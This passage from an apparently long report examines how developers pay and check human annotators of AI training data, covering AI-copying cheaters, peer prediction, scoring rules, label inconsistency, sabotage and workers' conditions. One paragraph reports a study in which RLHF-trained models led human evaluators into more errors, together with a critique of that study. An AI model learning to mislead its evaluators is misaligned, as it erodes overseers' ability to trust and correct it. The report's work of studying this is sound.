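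Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of language models' answers and on 3,459 social media comments that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. They treated the original labellers as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen genuine labeller would outscore a randomly chosen cheater, so 50 percent is no better than chance.

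| Data | Paying for agreement | Bonus and penalty | Bonus and penalty within groups of AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Comparisons of answers | 65% | 70% | 85% |

Grouping by AI label made a large difference only for the comparisons, which are the closest to ordinary preference data. It also made those results more dependable. The 10th-percentile score across trials was 77 percent with the new method and 43 percent, worse than chance, with the ordinary bonus and penalty. In most cases the developer needed AI labels for only half the items to do better than the ordinary rule.

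The method works best when the developer's model is the one the cheaters use. If the developer does not know which model they use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each annotator's score with several candidate models and keeping the lowest score. When cheaters use many different models, older statistical methods can do well, because the cheaters no longer agree with one another. The new method offers little protection against people who form an opinion and then mix it with the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting this may require checking many labels against known answers.

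Some genuine labellers scored below the average cheater, so a low score does not prove cheating. The five models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may imitate human preferences more closely, and people's answers would then have less in common beyond what the model predicts. The test only tried to detect cheaters after the event, so it did not show whether anyone would stop copying if their pay depended on the score.

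### How people respond to these payments

The few experiments with real people give conflicting results. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The truth serum gave low scores to people who claimed to know the invented items. Paying participants according to their scores reduced the number of these claims.

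Kong and colleagues describe a less encouraging experiment that Gao and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants who received a flat fee reported truthfully more often than those who received peer-prediction payments. Participants only had to pass on a piece of information they had been given, which took almost no effort, so those with the flat fee had no reason to lie or to save effort. The experimenters told participants what each combination of reports would pay, but not that honesty was an equilibrium. The peer-prediction payments may have led participants to guess what others would say instead of simply reporting their own information.

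A developer could tell annotators that honest work pays best, but most cannot check the mathematics. Miller and colleagues expect some to lose trust when an honest report earns a low score by chance, and suggest that independent experts or auditors vouch for the system. The explanation would also have to be true for each annotator. One with unusual tastes who keeps losing money by being honest will soon stop believing it.

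## How paid annotators behave and which assumptions fail

The models so far describe an annotator who has formed a judgement, decides alone what to report, cares about money or the trained model, and understands the payment rule. Real annotators depart from every part of this description. Researchers have measured how common some departures are, but the only evidence for others is a few people's accounts.

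### Labels without an opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same often happens in annotation. They searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice, and counted ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale as inconsistent.

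In PRISM, 20 percent of 683 such pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts, 36 percent of 673 pairs were inconsistent. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs, so the more consistent half of the annotators must have supplied most of the pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to an equivalent request in different words.

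Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt and the response were identical. In 25 of them, including a greeting, they thought the content gave no basis for a preference. In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. Because these cases were all inconsistent, they don't show how many labels overall lack an opinion behind them.

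In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, though the new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates everything above 90 cannot give two ratings 15 points apart, so the scale's upper limit may partly explain why consistent annotators gave higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering the labels would improve a reward model.

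A reporting cost $c(t, r)$ assumes that the annotator has a type $t$, which here is a judgement about the item. An annotator with no judgement has nothing to misreport, so neither conscience nor a truthful payment rule will improve the label. Under the bonus-and-penalty rule, such a person earns zero on average for the item even after reading it carefully, because their label doesn't help predict what a peer will report. This problem affects the results about steering a model less, since people without an opinion have no reason to steer.

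Annotators who disagree may still each hold a firm view. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that pairs of experts who judged the same item in the MultiPref preference dataset disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. Yet the experts' labels ranked the models in the same order as crowdworkers' labels did. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements about the safety of AI in mental health to different clinical philosophies. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, pairs of annotators agreed more than 90 percent of the time on clear-cut topics but only 56 to 69 percent of the time on contested ones.

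A developer can distinguish an unusual opinion from no opinion by giving annotators some comparisons twice, with the order of the answers switched. Suppose people with an opinion repeat their choice 90 percent of the time, and people without one do so half the time. Over ten repeated comparisons, someone with opinions has a 93 percent chance of at least eight matches, and someone without them has a 5 percent chance. Hiring more carefully can't replace this test, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks.

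Repeats are probably more useful for finding items to drop than for deciding whom to pay. If pay depended on them, annotators could become perfectly consistent by keeping notes or always choosing the longer answer. Repeats also cannot show when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive. Some developers accept this variety. Coyne points out that Anthropic's researchers in 2022 mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. Paying those workers for agreement would have discouraged the diversity the researchers hoped for.

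### Sincere mistakes

Annotators can also have a definite opinion that is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to research whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority of about five raters 80.6 percent. If raters made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right about 90 percent of the time. The gap suggests that people tend to make mistakes on the same sentences, and peer prediction would pay them for agreeing on them.

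Paying for accuracy does not remove such errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one. The evaluators read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, then decided which answer was right. They were wrong 41 to 43 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. When the arguments came from models trained with RLHF, the error rate rose to between 48 and 59 percent. On a programming task, it rose from 31 percent before RLHF to 46 percent after.

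The increase may not be typical of RLHF. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training set-up had cut off most of each passage, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. After they fixed this in one setting and switched to a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human study. The flaw in training does not affect the error rate measured before RLHF, but the evaluators had only three minutes for passages of several thousand words, so the human results mainly show how people judge when they cannot read everything.

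Penalties become very expensive when careful annotators make many errors. In the earlier example with two possible answers, 5 percent of items were golden and skipping the reading saved 50 cents. The loss for failing a golden question had to be at least $20 if careful annotators never failed. The minimum rises to $40 if they fail a quarter of the time, and to $125 if they fail 42 percent of the time. In the last case, careful annotators would lose an average of $2.63 an item to penalties, more than three times the 75 cents they earn.

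People who cannot judge the substance of an answer may judge its style instead, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns for code. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and so missed errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a small sample of conversations and found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. A higher lying cost would not have changed these judgments, because nobody was lying.

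Asking people only what they can judge helps more. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), data workers who rated healthcare chatbots found accuracy hard to assess but felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. A developer could leave accuracy to experts or give annotators better evidence.

Jain and colleagues tried the second approach. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time overall. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 61 percent of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71 percent of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when people judged these 280 sentences with the help of search results and quotations and the AI judged the rest. Showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. The search results and quotations stopped helping as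 the raters gained practice.

### Paying people to admit doubt

An "unsure" option would help annotators who have no opinion as well as those who cannot tell which answer is right. But developers and researchers often discourage its use. Jain and colleagues let participants say that they could not confidently assess a sentence, but asked them to avoid it and counted it as an error. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators judged whether a program was correct, stated their confidence, and earned these amounts:

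| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay for someone with no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| 50% (unsure) | $2 | $2 | $2 |

Claiming certainty pays best on average for everyone. Someone with no idea earns $3 more by claiming certainty than by admitting doubt, and a person with a chance $p$ of being right averages $1 + 8p$ dollars by claiming certainty and $2 + 2p$ by claiming 75 percent. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged the middle answer, and they caution against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

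A proper scoring rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the evaluator earns $9 - 8(1 - q)^2$ dollars, where $q$ is the probability they gave to the verdict that turned out to be right. Someone with no idea averages $7 for saying so and $5 for claiming certainty. But this rule also weakens the incentive to read. An evaluator who works out the right answer earns $9 under either rule, while one who reads nothing can now average $7 instead of $5. The reward for finding the answer falls from $4 to $2, so a developer who wants both honesty about doubt and effort has to make pay depend more strongly on accuracy.

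The rule also requires a known answer, which matters of taste don't have. For these, a developer could pay the normal rate for "unsure" and ask for a sentence about what made the comparison hard. This would discourage annotators from choosing "unsure" to avoid reading, unless they had an AI model write the sentence.

### Answers that come from an AI model

The theory assumes that the person who sends a report also produced it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors about OpenAI projects, and two said that people had been dismissed for using AI to do the work. One said it happened "all the time", and another shared a termination letter they said was their own. Mercor, which hires such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. These accounts show that the problem exists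 in commercial annotation, but they give no rate.

The best available measurements of AI use come from surveys. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk of using AI to write answers. They could not be certain who had used it, and many of the Mechanical Turk responses came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some participants were working together. Still, the difference between the platforms is so large that a single rate for all annotators would mean little.

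Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen answers they thought an AI had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60 percent. These figures include anyone who suspected AI use even once, so they don't measure the share of answers that AI wrote. Researchers worried about AI use may also have been more likely to take part.

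Nearly two-thirds of the 44 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes instead of six, although the difference was not statistically significant. AI may therefore save people mental effort more than time. If so, shortening the task may discourage pasting less than the earlier invented example suggested. Suspected AI use was also no more common in a survey twice as long.

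OpenAI's contractors also include reviewers who check other people's work. According to Cox, these reviewers may not use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. This caution is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80 percent of AI-written answers and wrongly suspects 5 percent of honest ones. If 8 percent of answers come from AI, 42 percent of the suspected answers are honest, compared with about 1 percent if 84 percent of answers come from AI. A developer with mostly honest annotators therefore needs stronger evidence before dismissing anyone.

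Annotators can also lose their independence without breaking any rule. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations by theme. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by an AI model and could accept or reject them. The table gives the results for conversations in New York with suggestions from GPT-4.

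| | No suggestions | AI suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| AI labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions saved no time, though an extra question about how helpful they were may account for part of the added time. People who saw them failed simple checks of understanding no more often than those who worked alone, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4, its average score on a standard measure from 0 to 1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the human labels had moved towards the model's, not because the model had improved. One theme, basing decisions about vaccination on data, appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

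Annotators' use of AI affects peer prediction the most, though scoring people within groups of AI labels, as described earlier, partly corrects for this. Mechanisms that rely on a preference for honesty may still have some effect if annotators must state whether they used AI.

The evidence for such statements is mixed. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked some participants at the start to agree to answer without AI, and the share suspected of using it fell from 4 in 50 to none. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. When asked afterwards, every suspect on Prolific denied using AI, even though the researchers had told them that their answer would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 39 percent of participants admitted using it. Asking for a promise beforehand takes little effort and may deter some people from using AI.

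Blocking copy and paste is less promising. On Mechanical Turk it seemed to reduce AI use, but 29 percent of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A developer would probably do better to keep AI suggestions out of the annotation screen and have a small group label a sample of items under supervision. The developer could then compare that group's labels with everyone else's to see how far the unsupervised labels had drifted towards the AI's.

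### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Most of the payment rules described earlier assume that annotators want money, and the models of influence assume that they want the trained model to share their preferences. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and wanted neither high scores nor a better model. This person said they tried to sabotage the training by either choosing answers at random or picking the worst.

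This is one anonymous account, and there is no reliable estimate of how many annotators do the same. It does show that saboteurs exist in practice as well as in theory. The contractor reported feeling guilty at first about doing this kind of work, not about the false labels. A typed statement would do little to deter someone in this position.

A few saboteurs do less damage than widespread carelessness. In the earlier example, where the true quality gap between two answers is 2, the fitted gap falls to 1.93 if one annotator in a hundred always picks the answer they think is worse, and to 1.68 if one in ten clicks at random. The contractor also doubted that they could have much effect, because hundreds of other people rate the same model's answers.

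The results on limiting each annotator's share of influence still hold, because they do not depend on why people lie. Penalties and peer prediction work less well against anyone who cares more about sabotage than about pay, although a developer can still use failed checks to identify and remove such people. In small specialist projects, where one saboteur could do more damage, a developer can have a second person judge a sample of each annotator's work, including difficult items that a saboteur would not recognise as checks.

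### Rules that workers cannot see

A penalty deters people only if they know about it and believe that honest work will protect them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. Workers complained about unclear evaluation metrics and losing access to work. Of those who had a set time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages may not hold for all data workers.

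Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter also spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of all respondents said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer, and such low pay weakens the threat of dismissal.

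Arbitrary dismissals weaken the threat of a ban further. In the earlier example, a ban cost an honest annotator $250, their gain from labelling another 1,000 items. Suppose those items take ten weeks, and at the end of each week one annotator in five loses access for reasons unrelated to their work. An honest annotator can then expect to label only about 446 more items, so a ban costs them about $112. The developer would have to detect cheating more than twice as often to deter it equally well.

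Some workers also have little to lose. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, which describes research on data workers in Europe, reports that about 8 percent rely on the work as their main source of income. It adds that algorithms assign tasks and sometimes set pay, often in ways that workers do not understand. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reports that non-disclosure agreements routinely prevent data workers in Asia and Africa from reporting harms or seeking a remedy.

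Peer prediction and the mechanisms that remove bad equilibria depend most on workers' trust, because each annotator often has to expect the others to trust the rules too. A flat fee with occasional checks requires much less trust. Even then, misunderstandings can distort labels when nobody intends to deceive. The data workers in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* became much more willing to criticise answers once they understood that they were evaluating the answers, not being evaluated themselves.

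Some vendors offer better safeguards. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public dataset of human preferences, says that the vendor Scale AI has specialists review pay disputes and runs a hotline for anonymous complaints. This description is not evidence that workers trust these arrangements.

OpenAI's reviewers have instructions not to tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, since people who know the clues can hide them. This secrecy makes cheating harder but leaves honest contractors unable to answer an accusation. A developer can keep the clues secret and still publish what it forbids, roughly how often it checks, and how to appeal.

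An appeal could consist of a short supervised session in which the annotator judges a few new items and explains each choice. Like the insurer's driving test, this is easy for people who do their own work and hard for those who rely on an AI model. The developer should pay for the session, so that honest annotators don't lose money by clearing their names.
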